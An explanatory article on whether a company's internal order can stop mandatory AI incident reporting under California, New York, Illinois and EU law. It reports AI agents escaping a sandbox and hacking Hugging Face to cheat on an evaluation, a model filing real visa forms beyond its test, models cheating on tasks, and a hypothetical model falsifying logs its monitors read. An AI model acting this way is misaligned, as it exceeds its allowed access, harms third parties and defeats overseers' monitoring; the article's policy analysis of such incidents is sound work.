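# Can an internal company order stop the mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents?

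## How an AI incident gets from a company to a regulator

In AI incident reporting, a company that builds or runs an AI system tells a public authority about an event in which the system caused harm or came close to it. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have reported their accidents for decades, but AI developers are newer to the practice. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some of them to report some incidents, and under all of these laws the authority relies on the company to send the report. An internal directive is an instruction, policy or contract term by which a company tells its staff to withhold some or all information from an authority. Such a directive may conflict with the company's legal duty to report.

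### What an incident is

Experts have not settled on one definition of an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident broadly as an event that harmed people, property or the environment (a harm event), or that could have done so but did not (a near miss).

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had a milder incident in 2026 while testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model went to the State Department's public website and sent in the real form instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that this happened in May and again in August, and left the department with 20 unfinished visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had stayed secure. Anthropic itself reported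 the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

The reporting laws cover much less than Wei and Heim's definition does. California's law applies to "critical safety incidents" and the EU's to "serious incidents", and most events on either list count only after a death, an injury or some other grave harm. A model that files stray visa forms may never cause harm that serious.

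### Why governments want the report

A developer can see things that nobody outside the company can, most obviously when only its own staff use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a 2026 paper, describes how a regulator trying to show that a model falls under its authority needs to know how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how the company uses it, but cannot compel the company to hand over those facts until it has shown that authority.

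Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found a related problem when they tested ten incidents, some with altered details, against criteria for deciding which events deserve an international response. For most types of incident, the developer had almost all of the early warning signs and the least reason to report them. They call this "detection asymmetry". A developer may also see that its model has helped somebody with a weapon but never learn whether anyone got hurt, while the people who can judge the injury know nothing about the conversation that led to it. The authority therefore needs the developer's information, even though an honest developer can supply only part of what happened.

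The authority can use incident reports in ways that no single company can. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that regulators can learn of new dangers from reports without having to list every possible harm in advance, and that pooled reports can reveal a weakness shared by several companies' systems. California's legislature passed its law, SB 53, a few months later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the law is meant to generate evidence, and that the state trusts companies to manage the risk but checks what they claim.

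Evidence from other fields on whether mandatory reporting works is mixed. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that made firms report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the prospect of having to report deterred careless practice. Bommasani and colleagues note low compliance with some mandatory systems, such as the one for adverse reactions to vaccines. They suggest that reporting may work better where the reporter and the regulator both want the problem known, which is not the case when an AI company has had an embarrassing failure.

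Many governments do not require organisations to report AI safety incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight jurisdictions without such a duty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan. Each duty the survey did find required an organisation to report on a model, service or deployment that it controlled itself. This is sensible because that organisation has the relevant knowledge, but it also means that the organisation with the most to lose writes the report.

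### Mandatory and voluntary reporting, and who owes the duty

Reporting is mandatory when a law requires it and sets a consequence for failing to report, and voluntary when a company or person may choose whether to report. A company order not to report has a different effect in each case. If reporting is voluntary, the order breaks no reporting law because there is no duty to report.

Voluntary channels still matter because most of the lessons come from incidents below the legal threshold for mandatory reporting. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm. If AI follows a similar pattern, a law that covers only deaths and disasters will miss nearly all incidents. But near misses are also what companies would most like to keep private. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, predicts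 that developers will not voluntarily share near misses that could damage their reputation, however much they are encouraged, and concludes that some compulsion is probably necessary. Bommasani and colleagues propose mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users.

In the autumn of 2026, the reporting route at the US federal level was less clear than under a statute like California's, which gives a company a deadline, an office to write to and a penalty. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it then put a defence official in charge of designing a way for them to do so, and a day later three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices.

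SB 53 places the duty to report on the "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A law can instead place the duty on an individual. Many public-health laws require the individual doctor to notify the authorities of certain infectious diseases, even if the hospital's management objects.

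A doctor whose hospital manager orders her to keep quiet would break the law herself by obeying. An engineer at an AI company who obeys a similar order misses no deadline of her own, because the reporting deadline applies to the company. In a large organisation, everyone can easily assume that the report is somebody else's job.

### The steps inside the company

An AI incident goes through six steps between the initial fault and the report reaching the regulator. The arrangement below is typical, but job titles vary between companies.

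| Step | Who usually acts | Where an instruction from above can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Engineers who watch automated monitors; users who complain | A manager decides what the monitors cover and how long the logs last |
| Internal escalation | The engineer on duty, then the safety or security team | A team leader tells staff to keep the matter within the team |
| Classification | The safety team and the company's lawyers | An executive presses for the reading under which the event is not reportable |
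| Decision to notify | The chief lawyer and senior executives; in grave cases the board | An executive refuses, or puts the decision off |
| The report | Lawyers, with facts from the engineers | A senior reviewer strikes facts from the draft |
| Follow-up questions | Lawyers, with engineers supplying the answers | Managers tell staff to answer narrowly, or not to speak to the authority |

Detection starts with software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring: fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower and more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other monitors periodically review the accumulated logs. People still catch many incidents that the software misses. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited in the paper, humans reported 38.3% of incidents.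 The study covered operational incidents in general, so the share for safety incidents could well be different, but the finding suggests that switching off an inconvenient monitor would not stop a company's staff and customers from noticing problems.

Engineers then sort the alerts, separating false alarms from real events and giving each real event a severity level, which determines who hears about it next. Sidhu and colleagues found no industry-wide standard for this classification, so an event that one company escalates to an executive immediately may wait in a queue at another.

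The delay can have legal consequences. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for general counsel (a company's chief lawyers), lists "discover" among the terms that the statute leaves undefined and advises them to define it. If an engineer sees the problem on the first of the month and the legal department hears of it on the eleventh, the company may have used ten of its fifteen days or none, depending on the definition. Whoever writes the internal definition has some influence over which it is, at least until a court or the state defines the term.

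Classifying an incident means applying a legal test to the engineering facts, and even a very serious event can fall short of the reporting threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California's government, this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had by then called on the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

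The Hugging Face case was public, so the state could form its own view. When only the company knows about an incident, no official can dispute its lawyer's decision that the incident did not have to be reported. Vague thresholds make this worse. Wei and Heim give the example of American car makers that denied certain faults were safety defects when federal rules were unclear. One of them later recalled its vehicles for those faults.

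If the lawyers conclude that the event is reportable, the decision to notify should be a formality, but in practice this is when the company confronts the consequences of reporting, such as bad publicity, an investigation and perhaps a delayed product. The people who weigh those consequences are usually senior enough to give orders to everyone who found and classified the incident.

The first report may contain little detail. Wei and Heim favour a short initial notice for severe incidents, which the company updates as it investigates, so that the government can judge early whether it needs to respond. Under the European Commission's draft reporting template, companies would likewise first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definitive root cause in a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers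 unless a formal investigation follows. Such questions would also make it easier for a company to disclose as little as possible.

The public also cannot easily check what a company wrote. SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though the state may share them with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. There are good reasons for the exemption, since reports may contain trade secrets or describe unfixed security flaws. But a former employee who suspects that the company left something out cannot get the report through a records request to compare it with what she remembers.

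After a report arrives, an agency may share the information, publish it, audit the company or take enforcement action, depending on its powers. How far an investigation gets depends on which records survive. Investigators need the technical logs, and Sidhu and colleagues say they also need organisational records, including those of how staff escalated and approved decisions. The organisational records would also show whether anyone gave an order to stay silent. Yet *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) observes that state laws do not specify what evidence a developer must keep or what investigation must follow a report.

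### Whether the order is valid, and whether it works

When a manager forbids a report, the legal question is whether the company still has to file it, and the practical question is whether the authority ever finds out about the incident. A hypothetical case shows why these questions, which people often confuse, should be kept separate.

Larkfield is a hypothetical AI company in a state that gives developers fifteen days to report any model that deceives its overseers. On 1 March an engineer discovers that a coding model that staff use daily has been falsifying the logs its monitors read. The safety team agrees that the event is reportable. On 3 March the chief executive writes to the whole team that nobody is to contact the state before the product launch in May.

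If the statute gives a company no power to excuse itself, the email is no legal defence, and Larkfield is in breach on 17 March. But the email has still kept the incident from the state office. Officials there do not know that the coding model exists, so they have no reason to ask about it, and they may never have one unless the engineer or one of her colleagues speaks up.

Now suppose the model had instead deleted a customer's files and Larkfield had restored them from a backup within the hour. The statute does not cover that, so the company does not have to report it to the state, and the chief executive's order does not override any reporting duty. But the customer noticed and wrote to the state office the same afternoon.

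## What the reporting laws require and which incidents they miss

An order to stay silent conflicts with a reporting law only if the law covers the event. The California, New York and Illinois laws use the same narrow definition of the events they cover. The best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, probably fell outside that definition. OpenAI published an account of it anyway, but a company that preferred silence would have had a reasonable argument that ordering employees not to report the incident was legal.

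### Who must report, and by when

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers send their reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section lists what a report must contain: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more after filing "may" send an amended report, but that section does not require one. For example, a developer that filed on day fifteen and discovered on day twenty that a model had been tampering with its logs for months could leave its report unchanged.

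New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, first proposed copying California's 15-day deadline and requiring a report only when an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and extended the requirement to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred.

The change affects anyone who wants to delay a report. Under the codified text, New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. A manager can put off a determination by asking for another analysis, but she cannot change the date on which her engineers learned the facts. The natural reading is that the clock starts at whichever moment comes first, but the text joins the two only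 with "or", so a company that waited for its own formal determination might argue that it had complied.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois Senate Republicans, in *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), describe it as requiring large frontier developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The 72 hours run from when the developer learns of the incident, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

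The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The Act does not set a deadline in days. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models does, but the Code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the Act.

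Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Their providers report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident happened. Until a provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also bars it from altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The American reporting sections lack this safeguard.

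| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Commitment 9 | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of a high-risk AI system |
| To whom | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
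| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Learning of the incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | Awareness of the incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely; at most 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
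| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| Required contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | Same as California | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Code: dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response; root cause to follow | Enough to show the incident and the likely link; an incomplete first report is allowed |
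| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In practice 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

The dates for Article 73 are late because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Until those rules apply, the reporting duty covers almost nothing.

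Congress could override the state laws, but by early December 2026 it had not done so. The main federal attempts have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting, and that Trahan's Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes.

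SB 53 already allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least about as strict as California's, and a developer may then choose to follow that instead. Even voluntary guidance could qualify, though a developer that chose to follow it and then departed from it would be violating California law. The federal rule does not have to require any report to California, so the state could end up knowing less than it does now. New York has the same mechanism but requires developers to send its office a copy of whatever they file with the federal government.

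### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The same four categories appear in SB 53, in the RAISE Act and in Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text of SB 315. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
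2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The categories for stolen weights, materialised risks and loss of control require actual harm. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is hurt, and it has several conditions.

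"Catastrophic risk" is itself a defined term. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
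- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These definitions leave out some serious incidents. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a company's most capable model. The thieves can run the model without the company's safeguards, but nobody has been injured, so none of the three laws requires the company to report the theft. Or suppose a model escapes its developer's control and does $900 million of damage to other firms' computer systems. Nobody is hurt and the damage is below $1 billion, so this is not a critical safety incident either unless the model also deceived its developer.

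Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if companies report only disasters, the reports will mostly contain information governments already have. Officials would learn of an event that killed 50 people without a reporting portal, although a report could still reveal that an AI model was involved.

The harm requirements came late in SB 53's passage. Days before the final vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill now limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, in order to address opposition concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell,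 2025) also says the law became weaker after the tech industry lobbied. New York and Illinois then copied the definition, so a concession to opponents of the California bill now sets the threshold in all three states.

The EU's definition is somewhat wider. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring system that discriminates against women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anybody. The definition still excludes near misses, because one of these outcomes must have occurred. The Code of Practice goes further for the companies that signed it by also setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.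 A signatory would have five days to report the intelligence service's theft, which none of the American laws covers.

### How a company can classify an incident out of the law

Under all of these laws, the company makes the initial judgement on whether an event qualifies. The California and New York rules require a report to explain why the incident qualifies, but they do not require a company to tell the state which events it decided not to report, or why. Officials must review the reports they receive, but have no document to review when a company decides that an event does not qualify.

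Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose model falsified logs, was in a state whose law clearly covered the event, so the chief executive had to send an email forbidding a report. If Larkfield moved to California, she wouldn't need to send that email. She could ask her lawyers whether the falsified logs demonstrated a materially increased risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Because the model writes code for office staff, a careful lawyer might well answer that they did not, and Larkfield would file nothing. It would quite possibly have broken no law, and no employee would have been told to hide anything.

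Other parts of the definition are similarly open to interpretation. A lawyer can describe a false log entry as a software error rather than deception, or describe the project in which it occurred as an evaluation. The definition also gives no baseline for judging whether risk has "materially increased." A developer that had already rated its model as dangerous could argue that the incident only confirmed what it knew. One that had never assessed the model could argue that it had no evidence of whether the risk had increased.

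A manager can also make sure that nobody collects the evidence. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess risks less rigorously, or not at all, if its reporting duty depends on what the assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for it. In Larkfield's case, the decision not to ask how long the model had been falsifying its logs would look like an ordinary budget decision.

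An incident that meets the legal definition must be reported regardless of how the company classified it, and a court can later rule that the company had to report it. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so an executive who overrules the published procedure creates a second violation. These developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. An unreported incident might still appear in those summaries. Members of the public, including a company's customers, can also file incident reports, though Cal OES is only required to review those from developers.

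New York's "reasonable belief" rule is the best of these limits because it depends on what the company knew rather than what it concluded. It stops a company from using the excuse that it was still deciding whether the incident happened. But it does much less to stop a company that knows what happened and reads the definition narrowly, which is the more likely problem, as the Hugging Face case illustrates.

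### What happened at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a serious breach of its systems and said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack came from its own agents.

Arnold and Llerena trace the attack to an internal OpenAI evaluation of its models' offensive hacking ability. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. For safety, they confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access.

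Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports OpenAI's preliminary finding that the agents escaped the test environment and reached the internet by exploiting an unknown vulnerability in a server that passed software packages into it. They then used further vulnerabilities and login credentials to enter Hugging Face's infrastructure, where they obtained information that would help them cheat on the evaluation. Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it. No human appears to have instructed the agents to do any of this.

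Over the following months, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI and outside researchers also found more incidents in which agents had used websites, or communicated with one another online, in ways OpenAI did not intend.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

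Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. If the intrusion had been a critical safety incident, and OpenAI had discovered it by its announcement on 21 July, the report would have been due by 5 August.

The three categories that require harm clearly don't apply. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. That leaves the deception category, which Arnold and Llerena break into three elements, all of which an event must satisfy.

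**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** On one reading, the agents deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena also give the opposite reading, that the agents simply used every available means to complete the task, and they note that public accounts did not show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. Breaking out of a sandbox is more like forced entry than deception. Logging in to Hugging Face with credentials may well have been deceptive, but the party deceived was Hugging Face, and the definition covers only deception of the developer.

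If the logs showed that agents had disguised their network traffic, deleted records or given OpenAI's monitors false accounts of their work, it would be hard to deny that they had used deceptive techniques. But a developer that monitors its agents poorly will catch less deception, so it will have fewer incidents to report under the only category that does not require harm.

To be reportable, the behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI could invoke this exclusion. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets the requirement anyway because, as far as they know, nobody designed the evaluation to provoke an attack on a real company. It appears to have used ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can carry out specific hacking tasks in a controlled environment. But the exclusion would probably apply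 if OpenAI's test plan turned out to have invited the agents to escape the sandbox or evade their monitors. The escape would then have been the behaviour under test, even though the attack on Hugging Face went far beyond what anyone had planned.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking ability makes an AI system's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in capability. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of an event that kills 50 people.

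There is a reasonable argument that the incident was reportable. The statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both, though not on a catastrophic scale. An agent that can find an unknown vulnerability, leave a sealed environment and enter another company's network might do the same to a hospital or an electricity grid. But if that potential were enough to require a report, nearly every advance in hacking ability would count as a materially increased risk, and a court would probably want more specific evidence. Evidence that the agents had also reached a hospital's systems would strengthen the argument, as would a finding by OpenAI's staff that the same methods worked against critical infrastructure.

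Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no obligation to report. Pho reported that California's government took the same view. The state's later lawsuit over the intrusion relies instead on public-nuisance and unfair-competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Arnold and Llerena's conclusion seems right on the facts public in July, though evidence of both concealment and danger to critical infrastructure could reverse it.

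The test's structure is as much of a problem as its wording, because an event must meet all three elements. If an event has an even chance of meeting each element, and the elements are independent, it has only a one-in-eight chance of meeting all three. A company often can't judge deception or increased risk without a thorough investigation, but a report is meant to help the government find out whether an investigation is needed. The New York and Illinois laws will not help when they take effect, because the 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

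OpenAI would have had a weaker case for not reporting in Europe. It has signed the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days, and an autonomous attack on another company's network looks much like one. Its lawyers could still have pointed out that the AI Act's underlying definition requires serious harm of some kind, and that one of the two models was not yet on the market. But they would not have needed to discuss whether the agents had deceived anyone.

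### Proposals to widen the triggers

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report, at a minimum, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one, even if it has caused no harm. They think deception should be enough to trigger a report but should not be necessary. More generally, they want companies to report events likely to change what the government or public believes about the risks: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security measures. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify on all of these grounds except the biological one.

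They also want laws to give governments more information about unreleased models. The existing definition of a frontier model depends on computing power, so an incident caused by an unreleased model can already qualify as a critical safety incident, and the report must mention internal use. But a model in internal testing will seldom injure anyone directly, so the harm requirements exclude most of what can go wrong. Companies are often the first and heaviest users of their own best models, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

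Rulemaking power would let an agency adjust the triggers as the technology changes, without waiting for a new statute. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* authorises the state's office to adopt rules to implement the law and to consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It is less clear whether the office could use that power to demand reports of near misses, because a company would object that the legislature had already defined what counts as an incident. California's law allows much less flexibility. Its reporting section lets Cal OES make regulations only to designate federal equivalents, and legislators removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

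Requiring reports of more incidents would still achieve little if the reports contained almost nothing. A company could meet California's requirements with a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report on the Hugging Face incident could have left unanswered, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what the agents' instructions had encouraged them to do, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. The researcher Stephen Casper first asked several of these questions. Arnold and Llerena propose giving agencies the power to specify what reports must contain and to investigate afterwards. Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53, also call on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

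OpenAI's own proposal is more limited. In August 2026 it called for SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. Chen quotes its definition of these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, rightly calls this definition narrow. It leaves out a model that deceives its own developer without touching anyone else's systems, as Larkfield's did. It does fit the Hugging Face intrusion almost exactly, and the word "could" means that no actual harm is necessary. In the passage Chen quotes, however, OpenAI asks for monitoring but not for reporting the findings to the state.

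Diario TI calls the request a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom argued for harmonising state rules with federal and international ones and did not mention SB 53 by name. Some other press coverage presented the request as a reversal by a company that had fought SB 53. OpenAI had opposed an earlier and broader California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

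### The case for narrow triggers

Opponents of SB 53 thought even the narrowed version went too far. The Chamber of Progress argued that it would force developers to spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Every report takes engineers' and lawyers' time, often in the same week they are trying to contain the problem.

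The volume of reports is a stronger objection. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, a small state office would receive thousands of notices about models that had faked a test result, and might overlook a serious incident. There is also a good reason to exclude evaluations. Developers try to provoke deception so that they can find it before release, and requiring them to file a report each time they succeeded would discourage them from looking.

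Complying with several slightly different state laws also costs more than complying with one national standard. At a panel in Washington in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is weaker than usual for incident reporting, because the three state laws use the same definition and apply only to companies that can afford to train some of the largest models in the world.

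Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting has drawbacks and suggest ways to reduce them. Companies could report less urgent incidents periodically, in aggregated and anonymised form. Wei and Heim would accept a short first notice with details to follow, and Arnold and Llerena would too when a full report would interfere with containing the problem. They would require brief reports in a wide range of cases and more burdensome disclosures only in a narrow range.

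This is a better arrangement than the current one. Objections about cost and volume are poor reasons to exempt the theft of a frontier model, or an autonomous attack on another company, from a duty that a few sentences can satisfy, though they are good reasons not to demand an urgent, detailed report on every misbehaving model. A broad and simple trigger also leaves less to interpretation. For example, an engineer can determine whether one of the company's agents entered another company's systems without permission, and an executive will find it harder to dispute the answer.

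### How many reports the authorities have received

Cal OES accepts confidential reports from developers and the public through an online portal. Its page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, explains what people can submit but doesn't give the number of reports received. The first official figures should come in 2027, when Cal OES must begin sending the legislature and the Governor an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's equivalent annual reports start in 2028.

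In Europe, providers of models with systemic risk have had to report incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. The AI Act does not require the Office to publish how many reports it receives, and the Act's confidentiality rules limit what the Office can release about each report.

A low number of reported incidents from California would be hard to interpret. It could mean that serious incidents are rare, or that companies are failing to report them. It could also mean that companies are applying the definition correctly, and that it excludes most of what goes wrong with frontier models.

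## Whether an order not to report has legal force

If an incident meets the legal definition, an order not to report it has no legal force. The company must still report it, and employees have no duty to obey the order. In California, giving the order will often break a separate law. But fines for failing to report are small enough in the United States that a company could save money by hiding the incident.

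### Why the order does not excuse the company

Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical company whose model falsified its logs, is a large frontier developer in California, and that the incident does meet SB 53's definition. The chief executive has told staff not to contact the state before the launch in May. Her order does not excuse Larkfield, for three reasons that build on each other:

1. The duty belongs to the company. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the "frontier developer" must report.
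2. A company can act only through people. When a chief executive gives staff an order about company business, the law treats the order as the company's own act.
3. Nobody can cancel a duty owed to the state by deciding not to perform it. The email is just written evidence that Larkfield decided to break the law.

Larkfield would still have failed to report even if its chief executive had no authority to give such an order, so it would not help for its lawyers to argue that the order was not the company's act. She probably did lack that authority, because under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, officers breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make the company break the law, even to increase its profits.

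SB 53 lets developers follow a designated federal standard instead, and it does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. A defence contract that made an incident secret could therefore override the duty to report it to California. The law has no similar exception for a contract with a private customer or an instruction from the company's own management. Developers may redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but this permission does not cover incident reports.

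Employees do not have to obey the order either. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, requires an agent to comply with a principal's lawful instructions. California's Labor Code similarly excuses employees from following directions that are unlawful to obey. An engineer who ignored the chief executive's email would not breach her duties to Larkfield. She could not file Larkfield's report without authority to act for the company. She could send Cal OES her own report as a member of the public, but Larkfield would still be in breach of its duty to report.

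Some restrictions on contact with the authorities are lawful. For example, a company may allow only its legal department to file official reports, so that the state doesn't receive conflicting accounts. But it may not forbid employees to contact the authorities on their own behalf.

Like an order, a confidentiality agreement cannot remove the duty to report. Under California's Civil Code, a private agreement cannot override a law established for a public reason. Many American courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* and refuse to enforce a term if legislation makes it unenforceable, or if public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A court applying either rule would be very unlikely to punish an engineer for telling Cal OES about a critical safety incident.

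The question is harder for near misses. If no law required Larkfield to report one, the engineer could not rely on the reporting duty to override her confidentiality agreement, and Larkfield might have a legitimate interest in keeping its research private. A narrow legal definition of an incident therefore makes silencing agreements easier to enforce.

### When the company knows

SB 53's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident. Suppose the engineer tells her manager about the false logs on 1 March, the manager tells her to drop the matter, and the board never hears of it. Larkfield might then claim that it never discovered the incident.

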